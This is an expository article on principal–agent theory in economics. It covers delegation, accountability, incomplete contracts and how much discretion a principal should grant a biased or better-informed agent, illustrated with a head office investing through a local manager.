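# Independence and Accountability When a Principal Cannot Fully Specify Its Goals

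## Principals, agents and the choice of how much to leave open

In a principal–agent relationship, one party, the agent, makes or carries out decisions on behalf of another, the principal. Employees act for employers, company directors for shareholders, doctors for patients and officials for the public. The principal can rarely specify beforehand what the agent should do in every situation, so the agent must make some choices, and the principal needs a way to hold the agent accountable for them afterwards. Economists have treated this problem most formally, but lawyers, accountants, political scientists and philosophers have also worked on parts of it, often using different terms.

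Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that the directors of joint-stock companies, who manage other people's money, would not watch over it as anxiously as partners watch over their own. A general mathematical treatment of the problem came only in the 1970s. In Ross's *The Economic Theory of Agency* (1973), an agent picks an act, the payoff depends on the act and on chance, and the principal pays the agent a fee that depends on the payoff. The principal sets the fee schedule, foreseeing that the agent will pick whichever act does best under it. Ross located the difficulty in monitoring what the agent does, though he noted that a fully informed principal might seem able simply to order the right act. Harris and Raviv (1979), who studied agents who would rather work less, observed that the two parties in Ross's model disagreed only because they felt differently about risk. Jensen and Meckling's *Theory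 of the Firm* (1976), which opens with the passage from Smith, defined agency as a contract that delegates some decision-making authority. It defined agency costs as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guarantees of good behaviour, and the "residual loss" from decisions that still diverge from the principal's interest. Jensen and Meckling expected to find such costs at every level of management in firms, and in universities, unions and government bureaus.

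### A head office and its manager

Suppose a company sends a manager to build a business in a new market. Head office is the principal and the manager is the agent. The right amount to invest depends on local demand, suppliers and rivals, which only the manager is close enough to judge. To head office, every amount from zero to $100 million seems equally likely to be right.

The manager also likes larger investments than head office does. This need not be dishonest, since a large operation brings status. Masschelein notes in *Agency Theory*, a textbook chapter on incentives in firms, that chief executives are often accused of the same thing, called "empire building". Suppose the manager always wants to invest $10 million more than head office would want if it knew what the manager knows. That $10 million is the manager's bias, the gap between the actions the agent and the principal prefer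 in the same situation. In symbols, if θ is the right amount for the company and b is the bias, head office wants θ and the manager wants θ + b.

Head office cannot learn the exact figure by asking the manager, though it might learn whether the figure is "large" or "small". If head office believed every report, a manager who knew that $40 million was right would report $50 million and get it. If head office started subtracting $10 million, the manager would report $60 million. Stein (2000), in *Information Production and Capital Allocation*, calls information about a project "soft" when nobody can credibly pass it on, and argues that small firms with a single manager are most likely to be attractive when information is soft.

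Even an honest manager would struggle to send head office everything. In *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, Jensen and Meckling (1992) use "specific knowledge" for knowledge that is costly to transfer. They point out that it is often obvious afterwards that one fact, such as a quirk of local law, would have settled the matter and been easy to send, but nobody knows beforehand which fact that will be. The manager would therefore have to send a great mass of local detail, most of which head office would never use.

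The two parties cannot settle the matter by contract either, because a court could not enforce a clause that said "invest the right amount". The manager will be working under an incomplete contract, an agreement that leaves open what the parties should do, or what one should pay the other, in some possible situations. One of several reasons contracts have gaps is that courts can act only on verifiable facts, those that a party can prove to an outsider. CORE Econ's *Getting the work done* gives the example of a restaurant owner who wants staff to serve customers pleasantly. The owner may see that a waiter is surly, but a judge could hardly decide whether the waiter had smiled enough to earn the wages. Head office may be in the same position a year later, when a director visits, sees a half-empty warehouse and feels sure that the manager overbuilt, but cannot prove it to a court.

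### What the principal cannot see

Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, gave the principal's two kinds of ignorance their plain names. Hidden information is something the agent has observed and the principal has not. Head office's ignorance of θ is of this kind. It can see to the dollar how much the manager spends, and still not know whether that was the right amount to spend. Hidden action is conduct that the principal cannot observe, most typically effort. Head office cannot tell how carefully the manager studied the market or how hard the manager bargained with the builders, and the results do not settle it, because luck affects results as well. (Economists also use "adverse selection" and "moral hazard", terms from insurance that Arrow thought really fitted only special cases.)

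Neither kind of ignorance would matter much without a conflict of interest. If b were zero, and the manager were as keen on the hard work as head office is, the company could leave everything to the manager and lose nothing by not knowing. In principle, the company can create this agreement by having the manager pay head office a fixed sum and keep all the remaining profit, like a tenant farmer on a fixed rent. The manager would then bear the full cost of every wasted dollar. Arrow objects that everyone dislikes sufficiently large risks, and the risks of a big venture are very large compared with one manager's wealth.

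Conflicting interests also do little or no harm when the manager can't hide anything from the head office. If the head office knew θ and could watch the manager at work, it would order the right investment and check that the manager made it.

A conflict plus either kind of concealment is enough to cause some loss. Arrow worked through a case of hidden information alone, in which a monopoly utility knows what share of its customers are heavy users but not which ones. Heavy users can take the cheaper package meant for light users. The utility therefore earns most by giving light users slightly less than the efficient amount. This makes their package less tempting to heavy users, so the utility can charge them more and they will still reveal themselves by choosing the larger package.

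The problem gets much worse when hidden information and hidden action occur together, because each makes the other harder to detect. Suppose the manager spends $70 million and sales disappoint. If head office knew how well the manager had worked, it could roughly estimate the size of the market from the sales and judge whether $70 million was too much. It could also estimate how well the manager had worked if it knew the size of the market. Because it knows neither, it cannot tell whether the investment was too large or the manager worked poorly in a good market.

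### Independence and accountability

Discretion is the range of actions the agent may choose among without asking. If head office lets the manager invest any amount up to $60 million, those amounts form the manager's delegation set, meaning the actions that the principal permits. In Masschelein's example of a car dealership, the autonomy of the sales staff depends on whether they need a supervisor's permission to cut a price. The paper *Decentralization of the Capital Budgeting Authority* sorts investment proposals into those that a division should approve without review, those that it should reject without review and those that it should send to headquarters.

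Independence requires both discretion and protection from being overruled or dismissed for how one uses it. An agent can easily have one without the other. A manager who may invest up to $60 million, but whom head office can overrule or dismiss at any time, has wide discretion but little independence, and will probably spend a good deal of time guessing what head office would like. A manager with a $20 million ceiling and a guaranteed three-year term has much less to decide, but can decide it without worrying about head office's reaction.

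Accountability is the agent's duty to report and explain its conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Bovens (2007) calls this judge the forum in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a study of European government. The agent first gives the forum information and reasons. The forum can then ask questions and pass judgement, after which the agent may face consequences. People also use the word "accountability" to praise officials who behave openly and fairly. Bovens separates that virtue from the mechanism in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, and the definition above covers only the mechanism.

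A manager who uploads every invoice to a server that nobody at head office opens is transparent but not accountable. If head office reads the invoices and disapproves but can do nothing about it, the manager has only supplied information. For Bovens, accountability requires that consequences be possible, whether or not the forum ever imposes them. The consequences need not be punishments, and can include a promotion or bad publicity.

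Judging a manager is difficult under an incomplete contract, because the parties never agreed on what the manager should do in the situation that arose. Head office can use a performance measure, a recorded quantity on which it bases pay or judgement, such as first-year sales. But sales may differ from what the company wants, and Jensen and Meckling remark in their 1992 chapter that employees soon notice when the rewarded objective differs from the stated one. Head office can also form an opinion of the manager's work. Arrow observed that superiors judge executives, and professors judge students, on criteria that nobody could have stated in advance.

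On these definitions, independence reduces accountability only when it protects the manager from being overruled or dismissed. Wide discretion does not reduce accountability, because head office can let the manager choose any amount and still demand a thorough explanation afterwards. Protection reduces it because overruling and dismissal are themselves consequences, and Bovens counts a forum's power to block or amend a decision among them. But a manager whom head office cannot dismiss may still have to explain a bad investment and lose a bonus over it.

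### The costs of too much room and too little

If the manager has complete discretion and answers to nobody, the company overinvests by $10 million every time, and pays for whatever slack work goes unseen on top of that. If the manager has no discretion, head office must name the figure itself. Its best guess is $50 million, which misses the right amount by $25 million on average and by $50 million at worst. Setting slack work aside, and supposing that the cost of a mistake grows in proportion to its size, head office should put up with the manager's bias unless that bias exceeds $25 million. (Permitting some amounts and forbidding others can do better than either extreme.)

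Jensen and Meckling make the same comparison for the firm as a whole. As top management moves a decision down the hierarchy, closer to the people with the relevant knowledge, the costs of poor information fall and the costs of inconsistent objectives rise. The decision belongs at the level where moving it further down would raise the second set of costs by as much as it lowered the first. Even at that level, the firm still makes some bad decisions because of poor information and others because of inconsistent objectives, so an occasional mistake, such as an overbuilt warehouse, does not prove that head office delegated too much.

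Unless the rule-maker is omniscient, rules that management fixes in advance shut out superior courses of action along with inferior ones. For example, a $60 million spending ceiling helps in a market that warrants $65 million, because the manager spends $60 million instead of $75 million and so misses the right amount by $5 million instead of $10 million. In a market that warrants $90 million, the same ceiling does harm, because the manager spends $30 million too little instead of $10 million too much. A ban on embezzlement does not have this drawback, because the company would virtually never have wanted embezzlement.

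Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2017), in *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization and Growth in Bad Times*, put the trade-off into a short formula. With probability α, the project that a plant manager likes best is also the most profitable one. Otherwise the manager's choice costs the firm an amount k. A headquarters that keeps control detects and corrects a bad choice with probability P, and pays C for the information it needs to do so. Keeping control is then worth

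P(1 − α)k − C.

A recession pushes this in both directions. It raises k, because managers resist closures and layoffs, and it lowers P, because a poor result in turbulent conditions is weaker evidence about the manager's choice. Theory alone does not settle which effect is larger. In data from ten OECD countries and from American manufacturing plants, firms that had given plant managers more power before the 2008–09 recession did better than centralized rivals in the sectors that the recession hit hardest. The firms had chosen their own structures, so this was not an experiment, but the structures were measured before the crisis and so could not have resulted from it. According to Chicago Booth's *Capitalisn't*, the surveys behind the result covered plant managers' responsibility for capital spending, hiring, new products, and sales and marketing. They measured discretion, so they do not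 show whether protecting those managers from dismissal would have helped or hurt.

Restricting an agent also changes who is responsible for the outcome, meaning the degree to which the outcome can be attributed to each party's own choice. If head office orders a manager to invest $50 million and the manager complies, but the market turns out to warrant $90 million, head office is responsible for the shortfall. Under the $60 million ceiling, both may be responsible. If the manager spends the full $60 million in that market, the missing $30 million is attributable to head office. If the manager spends only $30 million, the manager is responsible for a further $30 million of shortfall. Luck makes responsibility harder to assign (Arrow thought that one could hardly hold the president of a large corporation responsible for fluctuations in its income), and lawyers and philosophers have proposed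 tests for harder cases. But even the simple case shows that a party can be held accountable for an outcome without being responsible for it, since head office can demand an explanation from the manager and withhold the bonus for a shortfall that its own ceiling caused.

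## Why a principal's goals cannot be fully written down

Head office would not need a spending ceiling if it could write into the manager's contract what to do in every state of the market. Economists call such a contract complete and use it as a benchmark. It specifies, for every possible situation, what each party must do and what one must pay the other. In the survey *Incomplete Contracts*, Tirole (1999) assumes for this benchmark that the parties can foresee every situation, write terms for it and enforce them. They may still hide information or slack off unseen, so even a complete contract can produce disappointing results. Arrow's utility, for example, would have sold light users too little even with no gaps in its contracts.

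It is easy to write a contract without gaps if nobody minds a bad one. "Invest $50 million whatever happens" covers every situation. Hart and Holmstrom, in *The theory of contracts*, note that two firms could just as easily fix the price and quantity of a supply for the next fifty years, and that they presumably don't because so rigid an arrangement would be very inefficient. The hard part is making the terms vary with events in the way the principal would want. (Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, builds this into the definition, and calls a contract incomplete if it depends less on events than the parties would like.)

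Some firms write very detailed contracts. Hart and Holmstrom cite a study by Joskow of power plants that buy coal from a neighbouring mine. A large majority of the contracts ran for more than ten years, and some for fifty, with quality provisions and formulas that tied the coal price to costs and to the prices of substitutes. At the other extreme, some non-union workers have only a verbal statement that they have a job at the current wage.

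### Where the gaps come from

Sometimes a principal's instructions don't cover a situation because nobody thought of it or could have described it. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, imagines a power plant that needs pure coal from the mine next door. Coal can contain many impurities, and the parties do not know at signing which of them will matter. Ten years later, the impurity that matters turns out to be ash. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the mine may be within its rights to supply it. The parties can try to renegotiate, but that takes time they may not have. *Complexity and Contract* considers agents who must respond to an unforeseen event before anyone can revise the contract, and concludes that the best contract in that case depends on how closely the two parties' beliefs agree.

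Even foreseeable situations are costly to provide for in a contract. Hart and Holmstrom list the costs of anticipating events, agreeing what to do about them, writing unambiguous terms and going to court. They also discuss Dye's attempt to measure drafting costs, which charges a fixed amount c for each extra quantity a contract names. Under this measure, "buy 5 units whatever the price" costs nothing, and "buy 5 units if the price is 8 or less, and 10 units if it is higher" costs c. The measure overstates the cost of simple formulas. A clause that raises wages in line with prices fits on one line, but Dye's measure makes it infinitely expensive because it can produce infinitely many different wages.

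A longer contract does not always help, because some things are hard to describe. Hart observes that American contracts with private prison companies cover food, hygiene, health care, work and education in some detail, but remain seriously incomplete about the quality of the staff and the guards' use of force. With public bodies, the goal itself is often too broad to guide particular decisions. Tirole's example is the US State Department, whose task is "promoting the long-range security and well-being of the United States". That may well be the correct goal, but an official cannot tell from it what to do about any particular treaty.

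The parties may also know a fact but be unable to prove it. In an example from Hart and Holmstrom, a buyer and a seller can each make an investment that costs 1.9. If both invest, the product is worth 10 to the buyer and costs the seller 6 to make, so the joint gain after investment costs is 0.2. If only one invests, the product is worth 9 and costs 7, and the joint gain is 0.1. Each can see whether the other invested, but a court can see only whether the buyer accepted the goods. Suppose the contract sets a price of 8 for accepted goods and nothing for rejected ones. A seller who invests earns 8 − 6 − 1.9 = 0.1. A seller who doesn't invest earns 8 − 7 = 1, because the buyer would still rather pay 8 for something worth 9 than reject it. The buyer has the same incentive not to invest. No other price gets both to invest, and the best the parties can do is to have just one of them invest.

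Some contracts have gaps because asking for a clause would reveal something about what the asking party knows. If a manager insists on a year's pay in case the new market collapses, head office may wonder what the manager knows about that market. The manager may therefore prefer to go without the clause, even though it would be easy to write and a court could enforce it. Tirole (1999) describes ten years of attempts to explain missing terms by what one party privately knows at the time of signing.

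Parties often leave gaps in a contract on purpose because they will know more later. Hart and Holmstrom think it is rational to wait and see instead of planning for many events that are each unlikely. Someone must then decide what to do if one of these events occurs. The law supplies some duties that the parties left out, and a contract can also give one party residual control rights, meaning the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open.

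### Simon's model of employment

Simon (1951), in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, worked out when it pays to postpone the decision. In a sales contract, the worker promises a particular task for a particular price, as a plumber does who quotes for a new boiler. In an employment contract, the worker accepts a wage and agrees to do whatever the employer orders within some set of tasks. The employer picks from the set later. (Unlike a delegation set, Simon's set limits what the principal may order.)

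Suppose an employer wants a worker to do one of two tasks, A or B. One will turn out to be worth 100 and the other 60, and today each is equally likely to be the better one. The worker must be paid at least 10 for the effort of task A and 14 for task B. Under a sales contract for task A, the employer expects a value of 80 and pays 10, which leaves 70. Under an employment contract, the employer waits to learn which task is better, orders it and gets 100 for certain. The worker expects to do each task half the time and so will accept a wage of 12, which leaves the employer 88.

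Now suppose that task B is dangerous and costs the worker 60. The worker will want a wage of 35, which would leave the employer only 65, so the sales contract is better. This is because once the wage is agreed, the employer has no reason to consider the danger and will order task B whenever it is worth 40 more than task A, even though it costs the worker 50 more.

Employment is therefore worthwhile when the employer is quite unsure which task will be best and the worker does not much mind which it is. The same reasoning explains why workers agree to obey only within limits, since both sides gain by excluding any task that the worker would hate and the employer would rarely need. Raith (2023) refines and generalizes Simon's model, comparing employment with bargaining over each task as it comes up, which is a closer alternative than the sales contract.

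### Filling in the details later

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, challenge the assumption that parties cannot contract on events they cannot describe. Economists who model incomplete contracts usually assume that the parties choose their investments rationally, which requires them to know how much they might gain or lose and how likely each amount is. Maskin and Tirole argue that parties who know this can write a contract about the amounts alone and add the physical details once they learn them.

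Tirole illustrates the idea with a company that hires a researcher to invent something. Nobody can describe the invention beforehand, but the company knows that a success would be worth $10 million and wants to pay $7 million for one. The contract can let the researcher describe a technique when the work is finished, and let the company either buy it for $7 million or pay nothing. The company will buy a useful technique and refuse a useless one, so the researcher has the same incentives as if the contract had described the invention in full.

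An option to buy is not enough when the payment should depend on something like the seller's costs. For such cases Maskin and Tirole drew on Moore and Repullo (1988), who had designed procedures of at most three stages to get people to reveal what they know. Hart retells the argument with the coal mine. Suppose the mine's true cost is $40 a ton, and its manager reports $50 to get a higher payment. The power plant also knows the true cost and can challenge the report. If it does, the manager pays a large fine to a third party and must then say whether the mine will supply coal at $45. The manager will accept if the cost is $40 but would refuse if it were $50, so accepting exposes the lie, and the plant then receives the fine. If the manager refuses, the plant must pay a fine of the same size to the third party.

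The plant has good reason to challenge the manager's report only if the report is false. A manager who foresees this will report honestly, so the contract does not have to describe the coal, and nobody ever pays a fine.

The argument does not cover every case, as Maskin and Tirole make clear. Both parties must eventually learn the facts. Head office never learns what the right investment was, so it has no basis for challenging the manager's report. (Maskin and Tirole conjecture that being unable to describe events does no extra harm in such cases, but the hidden information still does its usual damage.)

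For this kind of test to work, the facts must also affect a decision the parties have yet to make. It works on the mine manager because only a manager with low costs wants to sell at $45. Tirole points out that no such test can reliably reveal an employee's past services if they no longer affect what anyone stands to gain. Suppose the manager in head office's new market bargained lazily with the builders three years ago, and the company has since sold the warehouse. A lazy manager and a diligent one will now respond the same way to any offer the company makes. This seriously limits the test's use for accountability, because a principal who holds an agent to account is usually asking about past conduct.

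### Why the procedures are so rare

Eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole published their procedure, Hart knew of no real contract that used it. Maskin and Tirole reply that familiar institutions such as auctions and options use much the same logic in a simpler form. Still, if the procedure worked as well as the theory predicts, one would expect to see something closer to it in use.

Renegotiation is one possible explanation. The company can pretend that the $10 million invention is useless, refuse to pay the agreed $7 million, and then offer to buy it under a new contract. If the researcher has no other customer and the two split the gain evenly, the new price is $5 million. A promise of more than half the value is therefore worth nothing extra to the researcher.

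Renegotiation also weakens the fines. A mine manager who has lied could refuse to supply at $45, which would make the plant owe a fine to the third party. The plant and the manager would both rather cancel the contract and share that money. If the plant expects this, it has much less reason to challenge the lie.

Segal (1999) modeled a buyer and a seller who will want to trade one of n possible goods but will not know which until later. All the other goods would be bad trades. A contract would give them the best possible result if they could rule out renegotiation, but if they cannot, even the best contract barely improves on having none when n is large. Hart and Moore reached the same conclusion with a simpler example in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999).

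Maskin's answer is to replace the fine with a coin toss. A party whose challenge fails has an equal chance of paying the other party a huge sum or receiving the same sum. The other party gains nothing on average, so it has no reason to sabotage a valid challenge, but a challenger who dislikes risk will still want to avoid the toss. Tirole also asks why courts that enforce contracts could not enforce a clause against renegotiation. Hart, who relied on renegotiation in 1999, now admits to some discomfort with the assumptions that argument needs: that the parties do not mind risk, that there are no third parties, and that the contract never becomes final.

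Another weakness is that both parties must know the mine's cost, each must know that the other knows it, and so on without end. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), which accompanied the Nobel prize for Hart and Holmström, Aghion and others showed in 2012 that such procedures perform well only under very strong assumptions of this sort. Even a small doubt could matter. If the plant hears a report of $50 when its own estimate is $40, it has to consider whether the manager lied or has better figures. With a large fine at stake, it may let the report stand, and then the manager can get away with lying.

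Imperfect information cannot fully explain why Moore and Repullo's procedure fails, however. Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, tested the procedure in a laboratory on buyers and sellers, some of whom knew exactly what the good was worth while others were slightly uncertain. The procedure failed to bring out the truth in a substantial number of cases even when both sides had perfect information.

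Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, traced the trouble to the fines. The procedures they studied had an arbitration stage and imposed large fines for lying and for using arbitration improperly. The fines led people to retaliate against opponents who had used arbitration legitimately. In the coal example, a manager whom the plant has caught lying might refuse to supply at $45, giving up a profit of $5 a ton to make the plant pay a fine too. A plant that expects this will hesitate to challenge the manager.

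Fehr and colleagues could explain the pattern by adding a taste for reciprocity to the theory, and they used this to design a new procedure that achieved high rates of truth-telling and efficiency. Their evidence is therefore stronger against large fines than against asking the parties to report what they know in general. In 2016 the Academy described the debate over foundations as unsettled, and Maskin himself suspects that people's limited ability to forecast their gains and losses may be the better explanation for gaps.

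### Contracts as reference points

Resentment is central to Hart's later theory. In *Contracts as Reference Points* (2006, final version 2008), Hart and Moore propose that people judge what they get against what the contract allowed. Someone who could have done better under the contract feels short-changed and performs grudgingly while staying within its terms, which they call shading. For example, a seller might deliver slightly shoddy goods, or a buyer might withhold information that would have helped the seller.

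Hart gives a numerical example. A buyer values a good at 20. The seller's cost will be 16 with probability π and 10 otherwise. Both will see the cost, but neither can prove it to a court, and either may refuse to trade. A flexible contract lets the buyer choose any price from 10 to 16 once they know the cost. A rigid contract fixes the price at 10, so the seller will refuse to trade if the cost is 16.

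Under the flexible contract, the buyer will pay only 10 when the cost is 10. The seller could have had 16, feels cheated of 6, and shades by enough to cost the buyer some fraction s of that amount. The buyer's expected gain is then

(10 − 6s)(1 − π) + 4π,

compared with 10(1 − π) under the rigid contract. If s is one half and the chance of a high cost is one in five, the flexible contract is worth 6.4 to the buyer and the rigid one is worth 8. Without shading, the flexible contract would have been worth 8.8. The seller does not resent the rigid price of 10, because the two parties agreed on it while the seller still had competitors and neither was yet dependent on the other.

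Fehr, Hart and Zehnder tested the theory on students in 2011. In Hart's simplified account, each buyer chose a flexible or a rigid contract, and two sellers then competed for it in an auction. The price started at 10 and rose until a seller accepted, which happened almost at once. After trading, the seller could shade at a small personal cost and a large cost to the buyer. Buyers chose the rigid contract a significant fraction of the time and earned more with it. If sellers were purely selfish, they would never shade, and buyers should always have chosen the flexible contract. Sellers with flexible contracts shaded a good deal when the cost was low, even though buyers offered them more than 10. They rarely shaded under the rigid contract, even though it left them with almost nothing.

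Communication makes flexible contracts work better, though the size of the improvement differed between experiments. When Fehr, Hart and Zehnder let buyers explain in advance how they would set the price, flexible contracts worked better, but the trade-off between flexible and rigid contracts remained. Brandts, Ellman and Charness allowed free-form communication in a somewhat different design and found that flexible contracts did better than rigid ones.

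The theory also explains why an employment contract fixes the wage and leaves the task open, which Simon had assumed. If both were open, the parties could quarrel over both, so fixing the wage confines the quarrel to the task. In Hart and Moore's model, the seller is an employee if the buyer has the right to choose the task, and an independent contractor if the seller has that right. In either case, the party without the choice may feel aggrieved. A manager may therefore do some work grudgingly if head office sets the manager's investment later, even if it sets the right figure.

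## How wide a range of choices to allow

If head office leaves the investment to the manager, it has to decide which amounts to put in the delegation set. Economists studying this decision usually assume that the principal cannot also tie the agent's pay to the choice. *Delegation and Discretion* (Armstrong, 1995) defends this assumption partly on the ground that principals often don't use such payments. Paying for one visible choice can also distort others. If a government rewarded judges for longer sentences, they might also start ruling against defendants on debatable points of law.

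### The best cap

Holmström introduced the problem in 1977 and developed it in *On The Theory of Delegation*. In the best-known version, the right action θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, which in the head office example represents $0 to $100 million. If the agent takes action a, the principal loses (a − θ)² and the agent loses (a − θ − b)², so the agent prefers θ + b. Because the losses are squared, a mistake twice as large causes four times the loss.

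Suppose the principal permits anything up to a cap c. The agent chooses θ + b when that is below the cap, and c otherwise. The principal therefore loses b² whenever θ is below c − b, and (c − θ)² whenever it is above. Averaged over all values of θ, the loss is

b²(c − b) + [(1 − c)³ + b³]/3.

Raising the cap slightly changes this at the rate b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when c = 1 − b. With that cap, the expected loss is

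b² − (4/3)b³.

This holds for b up to 1/2. With b = 0.25, the best cap is 0.75, which constrains the agent whenever θ is above 0.5. Those values of θ average 0.75, so the cap is the action the principal would choose if it knew only that the cap constrained the agent. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2024) gives this as the general condition for the best cap on an informed agent, and it also applies when some values of θ are more likely than others.

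| Bias b | Best cap | Expected loss with the best cap | Expected loss with no cap | Expected loss with the action fixed at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.042 | 0.063 | 0.083 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.075 | 0.160 | 0.083 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The best cap never leaves the principal worse off than no cap, whatever the value of θ. With b = 0.25, the principal always loses 0.0625 if the agent is uncapped. With the best cap, the loss is the same when θ is below 0.5. Above that, it falls to zero at θ = 0.75 and rises back to 0.0625 only at θ = 1.

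Head office's manager has a bias of $10 million, so the best cap is $90 million. That cap reduces the expected loss by only about 13 percent, because a manager with so small a bias does little harm even without a cap. A $60 million cap would be much too tight, making the expected loss more than two and a half times what it would be with no cap.

Head office does no better by asking the manager for a report and promising a set response to each possible report than by giving the manager a list of permitted amounts. A manager who knows the promised responses will send whichever report produces the one they like best, so the promise amounts to such a list. Anesi and Seidmann (2011) note this equivalence in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* and credit Melumad and Shibano with proving in 1991 that delegation is the best the principal can do here.

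Head office must also accept whichever permitted amount the manager picks. If it trimmed the manager's choices, the manager would inflate them, just as with reports.

### Closer preferences and better information

The formula for the cap implies what political scientists call the ally principle, which is that a principal should give more freedom to an agent whose preferences are closer to its own. The cap falls as b grows, and at b = 1/2 the agent has no choice left. Ball and Gao find the same pattern for an informed agent in a more general model, where a larger bias in every situation lowers the cap.

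A second prediction is that the agent should have more freedom when it knows more than the principal. If θ can lie anywhere from 0 to R, the best cap is R − b. The agent never wants less than b, so the choices that matter run from b to R − b. Suppose a consultant could tell head office the right investment to within a range of $20 million. The manager's bias of $10 million would then be half that range, so head office should set the amount itself.

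Both predictions have exceptions. Anesi and Seidmann kept Holmström's assumptions but allowed only a limited number of evenly spaced values of θ. In the simplest case, the new market will warrant either nothing or $100 million, with equal chances. If head office permits only those two amounts, a manager with any bias up to $50 million will choose correctly every time. When the market warrants nothing, the manager would prefer an amount between the two, but $100 million is further from that amount than nothing is.

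With a bias of $60 million, the manager would take the $100 million even in the worthless market. Head office should now permit $10 million and $110 million, which makes the larger amount just unattractive enough that the manager will choose the smaller one in that market. With a bias of $70 million, it should permit $20 million and $120 million. The extra bias raises both amounts without reducing the number of choices, though head office still does worse than it would with a better-aligned manager. The larger amount is more than head office would ever want to spend. Anesi and Seidmann suggest that academic tenure might work this way, with a university making its deans offer overly generous terms to good candidates so that the deans will be willing to dismiss bad ones.

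A principal may even prefer an agent who knows less. In the earlier case where any amount up to $100 million is possible, a fully informed manager with a bias of $25 million gives an expected loss of 0.042 under the best cap. Head office could instead hire someone who can tell only whether the right amount is above or below $50 million, and permit only $25 million and $75 million. When the right amount is below $50 million, this manager would ideally invest $50 million, which is equally far from both options, and so is willing to take the lower one. The expected loss is 0.021, half the expert's. Giving the expert the same two options would not work, because the expert would take $75 million whenever the right amount was above $25 million. Anesi and Seidmann show that for every intermediate level of bias, some amateur can outperform the expert, provided that θ has at least four possible values.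 They conclude that a politician who appoints less expert officials is not necessarily sacrificing competence for loyalty.

Greater uncertainty is not always a reason for more freedom either. Armstrong tried to show that it was, but could not do so without strong assumptions. Suppose the manager's bias is $25 million, the cap is $75 million, and some markets that would have warranted $40 million will instead warrant either $25 million or $55 million. Head office is now less sure what to expect, but it has a reason to lower the cap, because the manager will spend right up to it in the $55 million markets.

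### An agent who may be untrustworthy

In Holmström's model, the principal knows exactly how biased the agent is. Armstrong studied a principal who doesn't know this and so must set one range of choices for every possible agent. A government, for example, can vary speed limits by type of road, but it can hardly adjust them to each driver's skill or to current traffic. Drivers know these things, but some of them are reckless. A limit slows the reckless drivers but also stops safe drivers from going faster when conditions allow.

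Suppose the manager is perfectly aligned with head office with probability p, and otherwise has bias b. Under the same assumptions as before, the best cap is

1 − b√(1 − p).

If b is 0.25 and the manager is certain to be biased, the cap is 0.75. If three managers in four are unbiased, it rises only to 0.875. The unbiased managers then underinvest in the largest markets because the cap is set to limit a bias they do not have.

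Armstrong's general result is that a more reliable agent should get a range of choices that contains a less reliable agent's. One agent is more reliable than another if, in every situation, it is more likely to choose something close to the principal's ideal. Armstrong considered only unbroken ranges, so the result does not show that an unbroken range is the best possible rule. An incompetent agent who often misses the right action is also unreliable in this sense, so the result covers honest mistakes as well as bad motives.

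The direction of the likely mistakes determines which limits are useful. If drivers only ever go too fast, the government needs no minimum speed. If some judges are too harsh and others too lenient, a legislature may want both a maximum and a minimum sentence. Armstrong suggests that maximum sentences may be more common than minimum ones because people worry more about harsh judges. A minimum can also backfire, since a jury that considers it excessive may acquit someone it believes is guilty.

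### Leaving out the middle

Except where θ could take only a few values, every rule so far has let the manager choose any amount within a single range. In Holmström's model, a gap in that range does harm. Suppose head office forbids the amounts between $40 million and $60 million. A manager who would have liked $45 million picks $40 million, which helps head office, and one who would have liked $55 million picks $60 million, which hurts it. When all markets are equally likely, the two effects nearly cancel, but a gap of width w still adds w³/12 to the expected loss.

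If smaller markets are sufficiently more common than larger ones, the manager will round down more often than up, and the gap can help. With a constant bias b, the gap helps only if the likelihood of a market falls with its size at a proportional rate faster than 1/b. For a bias of $25 million, each extra $1 million in size must make a market more than about 4 percent less likely. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) worked out the best permitted set for a much wider class of preferences and probabilities, and found that an unbroken range is best when the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned.

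A judge's instructions can leave a gap in the range of verdicts open to a jury. Anesi and Seidmann describe jurors who believe that a defendant may have committed murder but definitely did not commit manslaughter. These jurors might be tempted to compromise by convicting on manslaughter. The judge tells them to convict on a charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that offence, so they have to choose between murder and acquittal.

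A gap can also encourage an agent to gather information. In Szalay's 2005 model, the agent has no bias but must do research to learn θ. A manager who hasn't studied the market would make a best guess and invest $50 million. If head office forbids everything between $30 million and $70 million, the uninformed manager must choose an amount that is probably further off, and the expected loss rises from 0.083 to 0.123. The gap adds only 0.005 to an informed manager's expected loss. The benefit of learning θ therefore rises by about 42 percent, which may be enough to make the research worthwhile.

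Ball and Gao combined bias with research that takes effort. The agent's effort determines its chance of learning θ exactly, and if the research fails, it learns nothing. When the bias is small, the best rule has a gap around the amount that an uninformed agent would choose. It also has a higher cap than would be best for an agent that already knew θ, because the agent has more reason to do research if it can act on the results. With a larger bias, the high amounts may do too much damage, and an ordinary cap is often best. In some cases the principal should permit a single isolated amount that both parties consider too high in every situation, which the agent will choose only after learning that θ is very large.

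In this model, the principal can also benefit if the agent is slightly biased. If the manager is unbiased, head office can penalize ignorance only by forbidding amounts close to its own best guess of $50 million, which hurts them both whenever the research fails. A manager with a bias of $4 million would choose $54 million when uninformed, which head office can forbid while still allowing $50 million. For the research costs in Ball and Gao's main example, the most useful bias was never more than about 0.045, or $4.5 million on head office's scale. Bias helps only if there is a real chance that the agent will learn little.

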